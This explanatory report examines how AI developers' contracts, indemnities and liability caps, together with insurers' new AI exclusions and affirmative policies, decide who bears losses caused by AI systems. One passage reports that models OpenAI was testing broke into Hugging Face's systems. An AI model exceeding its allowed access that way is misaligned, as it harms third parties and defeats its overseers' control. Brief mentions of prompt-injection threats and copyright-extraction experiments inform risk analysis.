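The promise comes with many conditions. Anthropic covers only paid use, and does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes to the output, its combination with other technology, or material the customer supplied. It also excludes claims that a customer infringed a patent by putting into practice an invention contained in the output, which matters to anyone who uses a model to design products.

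OpenAI's list of exclusions is similar but more strictly worded. Its indemnity for outputs "does not apply" where the customer modified the output or combined it with someone else's product. Anthropic's phrase "to the extent" lets a customer argue that a light edit had nothing to do with the infringement. OpenAI's wording leaves less room for that argument, which matters because few businesses publish a model's draft unedited. OpenAI also withdraws the indemnity if the customer ignored or failed to use a relevant filter or citation feature.

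Google Cloud gives two indemnities, one for outputs and one for its use of training data. The output indemnity covers only unmodified output from paid use of the services on Google Cloud's published list, and it ends if the customer keeps using the output after the rights holder complains. The training-data indemnity covers claims about how Google built the model, but not claims about a particular output. Google specifies that an agent's actions do not count as output, so it could argue that the output indemnity did not apply if an agent copied a competitor's catalogue onto the customer's website.

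Microsoft asks its customers for the most preparation. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* apply to customers that build their own products on its Azure OpenAI service, but not to those using ready-made Copilots with fixed safety systems. The customer must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test the product for copied material and keep a report of the results. For open-ended writing tools, the customer must also run filters that block protected text and attempts to get round the model's restrictions. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it did all of this.

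Even finding out which products are covered can take work. In June 2026 Microsoft deleted a paragraph that listed Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, as a covered product. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert noticed that Microsoft's summary of changes did not mention the deletion. Copilot Studio remained covered only because a separate page still named it.

The indemnity also tends to cover only the developer's direct customer. A business that buys software with a model inside it depends on the software company for protection, and that company may offer none. IPsoft, for example, does not cover its customers against claims that AI output infringes someone's rights. The advertising agency in the earlier example would be well protected if it bought from the developer, but could be unprotected if it got the same picture from the same model through a reseller.

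### What customers promise in return

Customers also indemnify developers, sometimes more broadly than developers indemnify them. The May 2025 agreement requires the customer to cover OpenAI against any third-party claim related to the customer's own application. OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to indemnities given by either side. A deployer harmed by a bad model can recover at most a year's fees, but if a member of the public sues OpenAI over the deployer's product, the deployer may owe OpenAI the full amount.

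Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, which also has no cap. They must cover claims about the data they supply and about use that breaks Anthropic's policies, but not every claim connected with their products.

In October 2026 ConductAtlas recorded a change by Google that applies Google Cloud's prohibited uses to AI agents as well as to the services themselves. An agent that carries out a prohibited activity can now put its owner in breach. Google's terms for American government buyers require a customer to indemnify Google for use that breaches the acceptable use policy, unless the law bars the customer from doing so. Government agencies can get such an exception because they are large and have legal restrictions of their own, while a small business usually has to accept the standard terms.

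These terms push claims away from the supplier and towards the operator, as channelling does in nuclear law. But compulsory insurance and an industry pool ensure that a reactor's operator can pay, and these terms come with nothing similar.

### A $40 million loss

Suppose a lender pays a developer $2 million a year for a model that assesses loan applications. After an update, the model starts misreading one kind of income statement, and the lender loses $40 million on bad loans before it finds the problem. The lender's AI insurance policy covers up to $25 million of the loss, a limit at the lower end of the highest limits CSIS found on the market.

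| Who bears the loss | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, up to its liability cap | $2 million | 5% |
| Insurer, up to the policy limit | $25 million | 62.5% |
| Lender | $13 million | 32.5% |

This is close to the best result the lender could hope for. The developer never promised that the model would read income statements correctly, and it would probably argue that the bad loans were an indirect loss. If either defence works, the developer pays nothing and the lender bears $15 million.

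The cap also limits what an insurer can recover. An insurer that pays a claim can often take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation), but the cap still applies. The insurer has paid $25 million, and it and the lender together can recover at most $2 million from the developer. An insurer pricing such a policy has to assume that it will get very little back, even when the fault was clearly in the model.

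### Whether the terms are fair

Anthropic's customers agree that the limits on liability are an "essential basis of the bargain", meaning that the price would be different without them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers like the lender, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $40 million through a fault in the model. Bearing those losses in full would cost the developer an average of $400,000 per customer, or 20% of the fee. The cap reduces this to at most $20,000, or 1%. Without it, the developer would have to charge each customer about $380,000 more to break even, and more again to hold capital against bad years.

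Developers can also point out that the deployer knows what it is using the model for. A lender, for example, can have staff check large loans, and it can stop using the model when defaults rise. The developer sees only the requests, and cannot easily tell whether one is for a real loan decision or a homework exercise. If it had to pay for every loss, it would have to either supervise its customers' businesses or charge careful customers for losses that others caused.

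This argument is good for losses that a deployer could have prevented, but much weaker for a hidden fault in the model. The lender did not train the model and could not inspect it, and even careful testing might have missed a problem with one kind of income statement. The developer has more control over such a fault, but the cap is the same.

The terms are hardest on small deployers. For example, a software firm spends $20,000 a year on a model, has assets of $500,000 and holds $1 million of insurance. A fault in the model causes $5 million of losses to the firm's customers, for which the firm is fully liable. The developer pays at most $20,000 and the insurer $1 million, leaving $3.98 million. The firm uses up its $500,000 and goes bankrupt, and its customers are left with losses of $3.48 million. The contract put the risk on the firm, but most of the loss fell on customers who had no say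 in the contract. The firm could have capped its liability to them, but they would then have borne losses above the cap before the firm ran out of money.

Contracts could set a cap between a year's fees and unlimited liability. A cap of five times the annual fee, for faults that the deployer could not reasonably have found, would let the lender recover up to $10 million instead of $2 million. On the same assumptions, that would cost the developer at most $100,000 a year per customer, or 5% of the fee. It would help the small firm very little, because its cap would rise to only $100,000. Small deployers need insurance with adequate limits, or a developer willing to promise an amount unrelated to the fee.

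### What a contract cannot do

A contract determines which company bears a loss, but it adds no money to pay for it. If the lender persuaded the developer to accept the whole $40 million, the loss would move from one balance sheet to another. A developer that made the same promise to 1,000 customers would have something closer to an insurance pool, but their losses may not be independent because they all use the same model. The copyright indemnities already have this weakness. A court ruling that a developer trained its model unlawfully could set off claims against many of its customers at once, and the developer has promised to defend them all.

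Such a promise is also worth no more than the company that made it can pay. Insurance regulators check that insurers hold enough capital for the policies they have sold, but no regulator does this for a developer's indemnities. A customer's chance of being paid can also depend on which company in a group signed the contract. Anthropic's customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, rather than with the American parent, so in a dispute they would look first to the Irish company's assets.

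Anthropic may soon have more money to meet its indemnity to customers, which has no upper limit. In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public, although its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the number of shares and the price blank. If the sale goes ahead, the new shareholders would share the cost of the indemnity. The company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors would give them good reason to ask how large that cost might be.

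When a customer indemnifies the developer, the protection also depends on whether the customer can pay. Suppose an injured member of the public wins $10 million from OpenAI over an application that a small company built. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI could demand the whole $10 million from that company. If the company has only $1 million, OpenAI bears the other $9 million, even though the contract sets no limit on the indemnity.

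Contracts offer the least protection when the victim never signed one. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was not using those models as a customer. Even if it had held an ordinary customer account with OpenAI, a break-in during OpenAI's own testing would have had little to do with the services that account covered.

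Such a victim is in some ways better placed than a paying customer. No cap limits what Hugging Face could claim, and OpenAI could not use its "as is" terms against a company that had not agreed to them. OpenAI also had no deployer to pass the loss on to. But a customer can point to a written agreement, whereas Hugging Face would first have to establish that OpenAI owed it anything, and Stan found no settled answer to that question. The two companies could still negotiate a settlement, but only after Hugging Face had suffered the loss. Without a settlement, Hugging Face would have to rely on its own insurance and whatever a court awarded.

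## What insurers cover and exclude today

A business that cannot recover a loss from an AI developer has to look to its own insurance, but insurers wrote most current policies without AI in mind. These policies usually don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never charged for. This is called silent cover, and it once applied to cyber attacks too. Over the past two years, insurers have started to specify whether they cover AI losses. A few sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes these losses, but many more have prepared exclusions, which remove them from a policy.

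### One wrong answer under four policies

Suppose a freight company's chatbot wrongly tells an exporter that its goods don't need an export licence. Customs holds the shipment, the buyer cancels, and the exporter loses $200,000. The exporter sues the freight company and wins.

The freight company might first claim on its commercial general liability policy, the basic liability cover that most American businesses carry. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A cancelled sale is none of these, so the policy would not pay even if a human clerk had given the same answer, and an AI exclusion would make no difference here.

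Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, is more promising because it covers financial losses that a firm's mistakes cause to its clients. If the policy does not mention AI, the freight company can argue that it covers bad advice whether a clerk or a chatbot gave it. The insurer might reply that it agreed to cover the work of the firm's staff, not the output of software. The freight company seems to have the better argument, but it might have to go to court to prove it.

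Explicit wording would avoid disputes over whether a policy covers AI errors. The insurer W.R. Berkley has an AI exclusion for errors and omissions (E&O) policies that would bar such a claim. By contrast, Testudo, a specialist agency, sells AI cover on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. Its policy covers a third party's financial loss from errors or misstatements in AI output, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big “I”, a trade association of American insurance agents.

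| The freight company's policy | Treatment of AI | Likely result for the $200,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Silent or excluded | No payment, because a lost sale is not injury or damage |
| E&O that does not mention AI | Silent | Probably pays, perhaps after a dispute |
| E&O with Berkley's exclusion | Excluded | No payment |
| Testudo's AI liability policy | Affirmative | Pays the amount above the deductible, up to the limit |

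A defamatory statement by an AI would fall under a different policy, general liability. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI-generated search summaries, a claim that The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* links to a company called Wolf River. If a smaller company faced such a claim and its general liability policy excluded AI, the claim could bankrupt it. If an AI failure stops a logistics platform and disrupts a supply chain, cyber or property insurance may cover the lost business, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

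Some losses are too small for insurance to matter. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, which cost the airline C$812, according to CSIS. A company with a $25,000 deductible would have paid that itself, however broad its AI coverage.

### What the new exclusions remove

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three endorsements, which are amendments an insurer can choose to add to a standard policy.

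- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury, so the policy could still pay if someone followed a chatbot's bad advice and got hurt.
- CG 35 08 is for a separate kind of policy that covers harm from products already sold or work already finished. It removes bodily injury and property damage.

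The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system or model that learns from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This definition clearly covers GPT, Claude and Gemini, but it may also cover more specialized software. For example, a model that produces a diagnosis from an X-ray arguably creates a response, and a court might have to decide whether it meets the definition.

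The words "arising out of" could matter even more, because they require only a connection between the loss and AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, warns of new disputes about how far the wording reaches. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no leading case had settled the question.

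Berkley's "absolute" exclusion goes further, applying to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley wrote it for E&O policies, directors and officers (D&O) policies, which cover claims against a company's leaders, and fiduciary policies, which cover people who manage assets such as pension plans for others. It also applies to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

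An accountancy firm that has never used AI could therefore lose its cover because it missed an invoice that a fraudster forged with an image generator. CSIS points out that an allegation of AI use is enough. If the claimant says the forger used AI, the insurer can invoke the exclusion even if the forger made the invoice by hand.

ISO's definition does not mention AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. It probably applies to most of them, because an agent running on a general-purpose model works by generating text and code. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (Big “I”, 2026) reports that some insurers have removed the doubt by naming autonomous agents in their own definitions. No standard ISO exclusion specifically for agents appears to be in force yet.

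### Filing an exclusion and applying it

In the United States, insurers in the ordinary ("admitted") market generally file new policy wording with the regulator in each state where they want to use it. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, the requests came from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

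Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, found a much lower approval rate of just over 41%, but regulators had refused fewer than 1%. Many of the remaining filings were probably still awaiting a decision, because the data covered only January to 21 April. Regulators had approved about 98% of the filings they had decided on. The few refusals were mostly for wording that was too broad, failed to define generative AI properly, or conflicted with a state's AI laws or the insurer's duty to defend its policyholders.

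By 31 July the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were in force. Each record concerns a filing in a single state, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records without attaching it to any policy. One record could also allow an insurer to change thousands of policies. The number of businesses that have lost cover could therefore be well below 2,369 or far above it, and the records do not establish the claim in the headline of a September article by Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

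Insurers have reason to file wording they may never use, because approval can take months and they may need it once claims start arriving. Big “I” calls filing a "back-pocket tool" and expects underwriters (the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts) to apply exclusions case by case. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but it has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

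Even Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Testudo's co-founder had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but he had an interest in saying so because Testudo sells replacement coverage.

Some insurers are applying AI exclusions. In its *Policyholder Playbook* (March 2026), the law firm Haynes Boone quoted one from an actual policy and reminded buyers that such terms are negotiable. Insurers in the surplus lines market, which takes on risks that ordinary insurers avoid, had started using exclusions before the ISO forms took effect. State filing records mostly omit that market, so they understate how far exclusions have spread.

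A company can also lose only part of its cover. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in Insuraviews's data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a primary policy has reached its limit. Suppose a company believes it has $11 million of cover, from a $1 million primary policy that doesn't mention AI and a $10 million umbrella policy with an AI exclusion. If a chatbot's bad advice injures someone and the claim comes to $5 million, the primary insurer pays $1 million and the company must pay the other $4 million itself.

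Sublimits can have a similar effect. CSIS describes insurers that still cover AI losses under their cyber and E&O policies but will pay only a small fraction of the policy's limit for them. A $10 million policy might pay no more than $250,000 for AI losses.

Lam defended exclusions, arguing that an insurer unable to exclude AI might refuse to insure the business at all. That is a fair point about general liability policies, which insurers often sell cheaply to firms whose use of AI they know nothing about. But an exclusion that covers every use of AI treats a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that lets an AI agent run its warehouse. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

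Competition may do more than argument to discourage insurers from excluding AI risks. McMullin noted that aggressive exclusions make a policy less attractive now that nearly every business uses AI, and she expected some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead of refusing to cover them.

### Policies that expressly cover AI

Affirmative policies differ most in what triggers payment. Liability policies from Armilla, AIUC and Testudo pay when the policyholder owes somebody damages. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, which pays when a model performs worse than its seller guaranteed. Leung and colleagues describe it as insurance for that guarantee, with Munich Re covering what the seller then owes its customers.

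Suppose a software company guarantees that its model will read 95% of a customer's invoices correctly over a year, and promises to pay $100,000 for each percentage point below that, up to $500,000. If the model reads only 92% correctly, the company owes $300,000 and its insurer pays. The customer does not have to prove that anyone was careless or how much the errors cost.

Now suppose the model reads 97% of invoices correctly, but one of its mistakes sends $2 million to the wrong supplier and the money can't be recovered. The guarantee pays nothing, because the model was more accurate than promised. A liability policy could pay the $2 million if the software company was legally liable for the loss. But it would do little for a customer whose model had slowly become less accurate without causing a loss that a court would recognise.

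A performance guarantee needs a defined task with answers that someone can check. Mortgage screening fits that requirement well, and CSIS reports that Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. A chatbot that 5,000 employees use for many different tasks would be much harder to guarantee. The same difficulty keeps developers from promising accurate answers in their standard terms.

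Liability policies can cover a wider range of uses, but their limits are modest. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own safety standard. CSIS gives the same range, $25 million to $50 million, for the highest limits in the specialist market, so Testudo, aiSure and CFC probably don't offer more.

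CFC, another specialist insurer, instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines in June 2026. A company that buys a separate AI policy alongside its cyber and E&O policies may find three insurers disputing which of them should pay. Such a dispute is less likely when one insurer adds AI wording to the policies it already sells.

Testudo began selling its policy in January 2026 to businesses that use other companies' models, for example in customer service. It would not insure companies that develop generative AI or customise a foundation model, reasoning that their technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance already covered them. Leung and colleagues found that technology E&O often excludes AI that a company builds itself, or provides too little cover for it. A small company that adapts a general-purpose model and sells the result could therefore find that neither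 Testudo nor its existing insurer will cover it.

Building contractors may also have trouble finding replacement coverage. Trades Coverage found no standalone product in the admitted market that replaces the coverage they lose under the new exclusions. By contrast, when insurers removed cyber losses from general policies, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance. The gap in AI coverage may already be closing, since HSB, a Munich Re company, launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026.

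### Counting what insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues provide the most detailed map of this market, comparing 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The threats, taken mainly from the OWASP and MITRE security catalogues, range from false statements and biased decisions to hidden instructions that hijack an agent. The insurance items are 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older kinds of policy such as cyber and D&O, and six sets of exclusions.

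Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious classification.

| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
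| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| None, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The last column reflects what insurers claim in public, not what they have paid, and the researchers caution against reading it as evidence that insurers cover more than half of AI risks. If a product page mentioned "hallucination" (a model's confident false statement), they counted hallucination as covered without seeing the contract. They expect that a study of actual policy wording would find considerably less cover.

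The method also favours products advertised in broad terms, because a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" can count as covering many more threats than a narrow promise that is easier to enforce. The researchers classified AIUC as covering 44 of the 55 threats and aiSure as covering 12, although aiSure is the older product and has a more precise trigger.

The percentages also depend on which products the study included. More than half were AI products, and each counted as much as the whole existing market for cyber insurance. Adding ten ordinary policies that do not mention AI would have lowered the share expressly covered without any business losing cover.

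Berkley's absolute exclusion removes 39 of the 55 threats from coverage. By the researchers' cautious count, the ISO forms remove only three, because the count includes only threats that the published wording directly captures. The researchers warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would remove many more.

A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, shows much less cover. CSIS reproduces it and counts 112 combinations of 14 AI risks and eight ordinary kinds of business insurance. Cover is available in 13 of them, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90, or 80%. But a company needs only one policy that covers a given loss, and many of the 90 combinations would be excluded even if AI were not involved. Employment insurance, for example, does not pay for a factory fire, whatever the cause. The table is good evidence that AI cover is scattered across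 different policies, but neither its 80% nor the other study's 52.7% is a good measure of how much AI risk is insured.

Insurers claim that eight products cover hallucination and nine cover intellectual property infringement, so a buyer worried about either has some choice. They don't claim that any product covers shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI tools their employer has not approved, and several exclusions rule it out. This gap matters because an employer has little chance of checking the output of a tool it does not know its staff are using.

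### What the developers have bought

The companies that train the models have the largest potential losses and, relative to those losses, very little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon, according to people familiar with the policy. Another person familiar with it said the amount was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a copy of the report). All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI was facing.

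Even if the higher figure is right and the policy covers copyright claims, it would pay only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with authors. Anthropic may not be paying all of that itself, despite CSIS's account. Semafor, summarising the Financial Times, reported that only some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, so insurers may have paid a large share, a token amount or nothing.

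Beyond copyright, Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warns that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, may lack "sufficient capacity" for a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's current policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage".

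Companies selling shares have a strong incentive to list anything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over risks left out of a prospectus. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance available, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it and the broker Aon has given a similar account. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on such risks, told the Financial Times that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that provide models.

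OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captive insurers of their own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive can bring tax advantages and buy reinsurance, which ordinary companies generally cannot buy directly. It also sets money aside for claims before anyone makes them.

By itself, though, a captive transfers no risk. CSIS calls it a "balance sheet partition". Suppose a developer puts $200 million into a captive and then loses a $300 million lawsuit. The captive pays $200 million and the developer pays the remaining $100 million. The developer's shareholders own both companies, so they bear the entire $300 million, as they would have without the captive.

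The result changes if the captive buys reinsurance. If a reinsurer had agreed to cover $150 million of the captive's $200 million, the shareholders would have lost $150 million plus the price of the reinsurance. But the captive would have to find a reinsurer willing to take on a developer's risks, and developers are considering captives largely because few insurers are willing to do so. Several developers could share losses by owning a captive together, but this would not help them if the same court ruling caused losses for all of them.

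A captive also covers only claims against the developer that owns it, and gives deployers no new right to recover losses above the cap in the developer's contract.

### Whether the fears are exaggerated

In May 2026 two American law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued that fears about whether AI can be insured are exaggerated. Much of what has happened in the market supports their view. The ISO exclusions are optional, AIG has no current plans to use its own, and buyers can negotiate. Some insurers began selling new AI policies at about the same time as others began filing exclusions. The speakers from Insuraviews expect some future exclusions to leave cover in place for AI use that a company discloses and an insurer can audit.

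Many AI losses are also familiar losses with a new cause. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurers have covered mistakes like the freight company's for decades, and they can ask how often staff check the chatbot's answers much as they would ask how a firm trains its clerks. Leung and colleagues judged that hallucination and the gradual decline in a model's accuracy substantially meet all six of their criteria for insurability.

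Demand is also high. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Insurers usually respond when customers offer to pay more, though actual sales may disappoint because respondents did not have to commit to buying.

The strongest reply is that policy limits are too low for the largest losses. A $50 million policy is ample for the freight company and most businesses like it, but it would have covered about 3% of Anthropic's settlement. An AI policy that reliably paid small claims would show that insurers can meet most deployers' needs, but not that they can cover developers or a deployer whose model makes the same mistake in a million loan decisions.

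Another difficulty is that an insurer can add an exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, usually once a year, while new cover takes much longer to grow. Cyber insurance has existed for more than 25 years and still excludes some of the worst attacks. If the highest limit for AI doubled every year from today's $50 million, it would take five years to pass $1.5 billion. A business that loses its silent cover at renewal has to bear its own AI losses until it finds a replacement.

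Abraham and Sharkey's conclusion therefore holds up well for ordinary deployers, although some will fare badly for a year or two while exclusions spread faster than new policies. It is much less convincing for developers. The freight company can already buy a policy that should pay its $200,000 claim, but OpenAI reportedly obtained at most $300 million of cover, even with one of the world's largest brokers working for it.

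## Setting a price without a loss record

Insurers who exclude AI or keep its limits low often explain that they lack the data to price it. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. To price a policy, an insurer must estimate how often losses will happen (frequency) and how much each will cost (severity).
2. Those estimates come from past losses.
3. AI has few recorded losses, and they soon go out of date.
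4. So no insurer can set a dependable price for AI cover.

Insurers need loss estimates to price the risks of general-purpose AI, and the record of past losses is short. But those estimates do not have to come only from past losses, because insurers have priced new dangers before with very little information.

### How much a short record matters

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms and ten of them make a claim in the first year. Its best estimate of each firm's yearly chance of a claim is 1%. If claims are independent, the typical error in a count is about the square root of the count, or roughly three claims here. The true chance could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%, so the price could be wrong by nearly a third. With 100 claims the typical error falls to 10%, but at ten claims a year the insurer would need ten years to record that many.

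A ten-year loss record helps insurers price cover for house fires, but AI changes too quickly for such a record to be as useful. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can finish on its own doubles about every four months, which makes it eight times longer over a one-year policy. Claims from a chatbot that only answered questions are a poor guide to an agent that moves money. The record also lags behind events because lawsuits can take years, and many end in private settlements. Some failures are never recorded because an agent can keep producing plausible but wrong results without crashing.

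Severity is also hard to estimate because recorded losses vary so widely, from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was more than two million times as much. If an insurer had records of 1,000 claims of $600 each and one of $1.5 billion, the average claim would be about $1.5 million with the largest included and $600 without it, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on one claim.

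A policy limit removes much of this difficulty. If the insurer pays at most $1 million per claim, the average in the same file is about $1,600, and the policyholder bears the rest of the largest loss.

Insurers can also use past claims for older kinds of loss, such as defamation or bad tax advice by humans, to make a reasonable first estimate of severity. These claims are much less useful for estimating frequency, because a model may make mistakes at a very different rate from an accountant.

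### Where generative AI scores worst

In their October 2025 report for the Geneva Association, Jia and colleagues scored generative AI on Berliner's nine criteria of insurability. They graded each criterion as presenting minimal challenges, some challenges, or a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. All the worst grades were for actuarial criteria, and in their summary they highlight maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

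Loss frequency, the criterion most directly about missing data, is not one of those three. Jia and colleagues say that the shortage of past incidents makes frequency hard to estimate, but they expect enough losses to accumulate in the medium term. They worry more that losses will be large and that insurers will struggle to check what their customers are doing.

The researchers stress that their grades are judgements, and the grades apply to generative AI as a whole. The average loss from one use, such as a shop's chatbot, may be moderate. But information asymmetry is a problem for nearly every policy, and a longer record of past claims would not remove it.

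### Careful and careless buyers

Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful firms and half are careless, and the insurer cannot tell which are which. The careful firms have staff check what their AI agents do and expect to lose $20,000 a year, while the careless firms let their agents run unsupervised and expect to lose $100,000. If everyone buys insurance, the insurer breaks even on claims by charging every firm $60,000 a year.

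A careful firm might pay $30,000 to insure against an uncertain loss that averages $20,000, but it is unlikely to pay $60,000, so the careful firms leave. The insurer then loses $40,000 a year on each remaining customer and has to raise the price to $100,000. This process, called adverse selection, leaves the careful firms without insurance even though a lower price would have suited both them and the insurer.

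Firms' AI systems do seem to differ this much. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable and of similar age, but the results varied greatly, apparently mainly because of the companies' safeguards. An insurer that priced copyright risk by capability alone would have charged all the companies about the same.

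A test can keep careful firms in the market even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 90% of careful firms pass and 10% of careless ones do. Then nine in ten of the firms that pass are careful, and the average expected loss among those that pass is $28,000. If the test costs $5,000, a firm that passes would pay $33,000, not counting the insurer's expenses. Some careful firms would still refuse to buy insurance, but far fewer than at $60,000.

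The insurer also has to pass on enough of the difference. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. In this example, a 40% discount from $100,000 gives a price of $60,000, which is still three times what the careful firm expects to lose.

The best evidence on who wants AI insurance is the Geneva Association's survey of 600 insurance buyers. Jia and colleagues ran it in February 2025, with 100 respondents each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All respondents used generative AI at work, had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, and had a say in the decision. Firms that used AI more often, or had suffered a severe failure, showed more demand for cover, but frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand.

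The researchers suggest that this pattern may indicate adverse selection, but it could also just show that firms with more to lose want more insurance, as they do in every market. Adverse selection occurs only when the insurer can't tell riskier firms from safer ones. An insurer can ask about past failures and usage and charge accordingly, although it depends on honest answers from firms that may not understand their own systems.

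The researchers also urge caution about the share of firms that would pay at least 10% more in premiums, which they call surprisingly high at more than two-thirds. For a firm that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, 10% is $10,000, only half of what the careful firm in the example expects to lose. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would pay at least 10% more. More than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI. If they are relying on silent cover, many may not seriously consider buying more until an insurer refuses a claim.

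Insurance can also make a firm less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose checking an agent's work costs $30,000 a year and cuts expected losses from $100,000 to $20,000. An uninsured firm should pay for the checks. But if a policy covers every loss and its price does not depend on the checks, the firm saves $30,000 by dropping them, and the insurer's expected claims rise by $80,000.

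Leaving part of each loss with the policyholder can restore the incentive. The checks save the firm $40,000 if it bears half of every loss, which makes them worth keeping, but only $20,000 if it bears a quarter, so it will drop them. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers could instead require audits, incident reports or limits on how customers use AI. These conditions work only if the insurer finds out when a customer breaks them, and a customer can replace its model or expand an agent's permissions the day after the policy starts.

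### What underwriters know about their customers

In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for insurers at Lloyd's, surveyed its members about AI losses. It announced the results in *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026). Underwriters gave 94% of the 144 responses. In 45% of responses, customers' risk management was rated adequate to make the risk acceptable in most cases. It was rated adequate to prevent a severe loss in 37% and inadequate in 18%.

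These opinions rested on little evidence. The Lloyd's Market Association describes insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and says they collect little information about it when they sell a policy. They also lack claims data showing where AI contributed to a loss. Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer.

In one of the survey's scenarios, an AI system gave a professional firm's clients bad advice. About 89% of respondents thought firms were managing this risk adequately, yet 33% did not know whether firms were testing their AI adequately. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so the 89% represents at most 17 people. The survey is good evidence that the people who price the policies are mostly guessing, but it is a poor measure of how well businesses manage AI.

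Trout and colleagues contrast the underwriters' confidence with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. They write that nearly half of the underwriters considered customers' risk management adequate, apparently counting only the 45%. Adding the 37% would make the contrast greater. But the two results are less contradictory than they look, because the Lloyd's survey covered every kind of AI, including self-driving cars, and a firm can manage a simple chatbot well without any system for governing agents.

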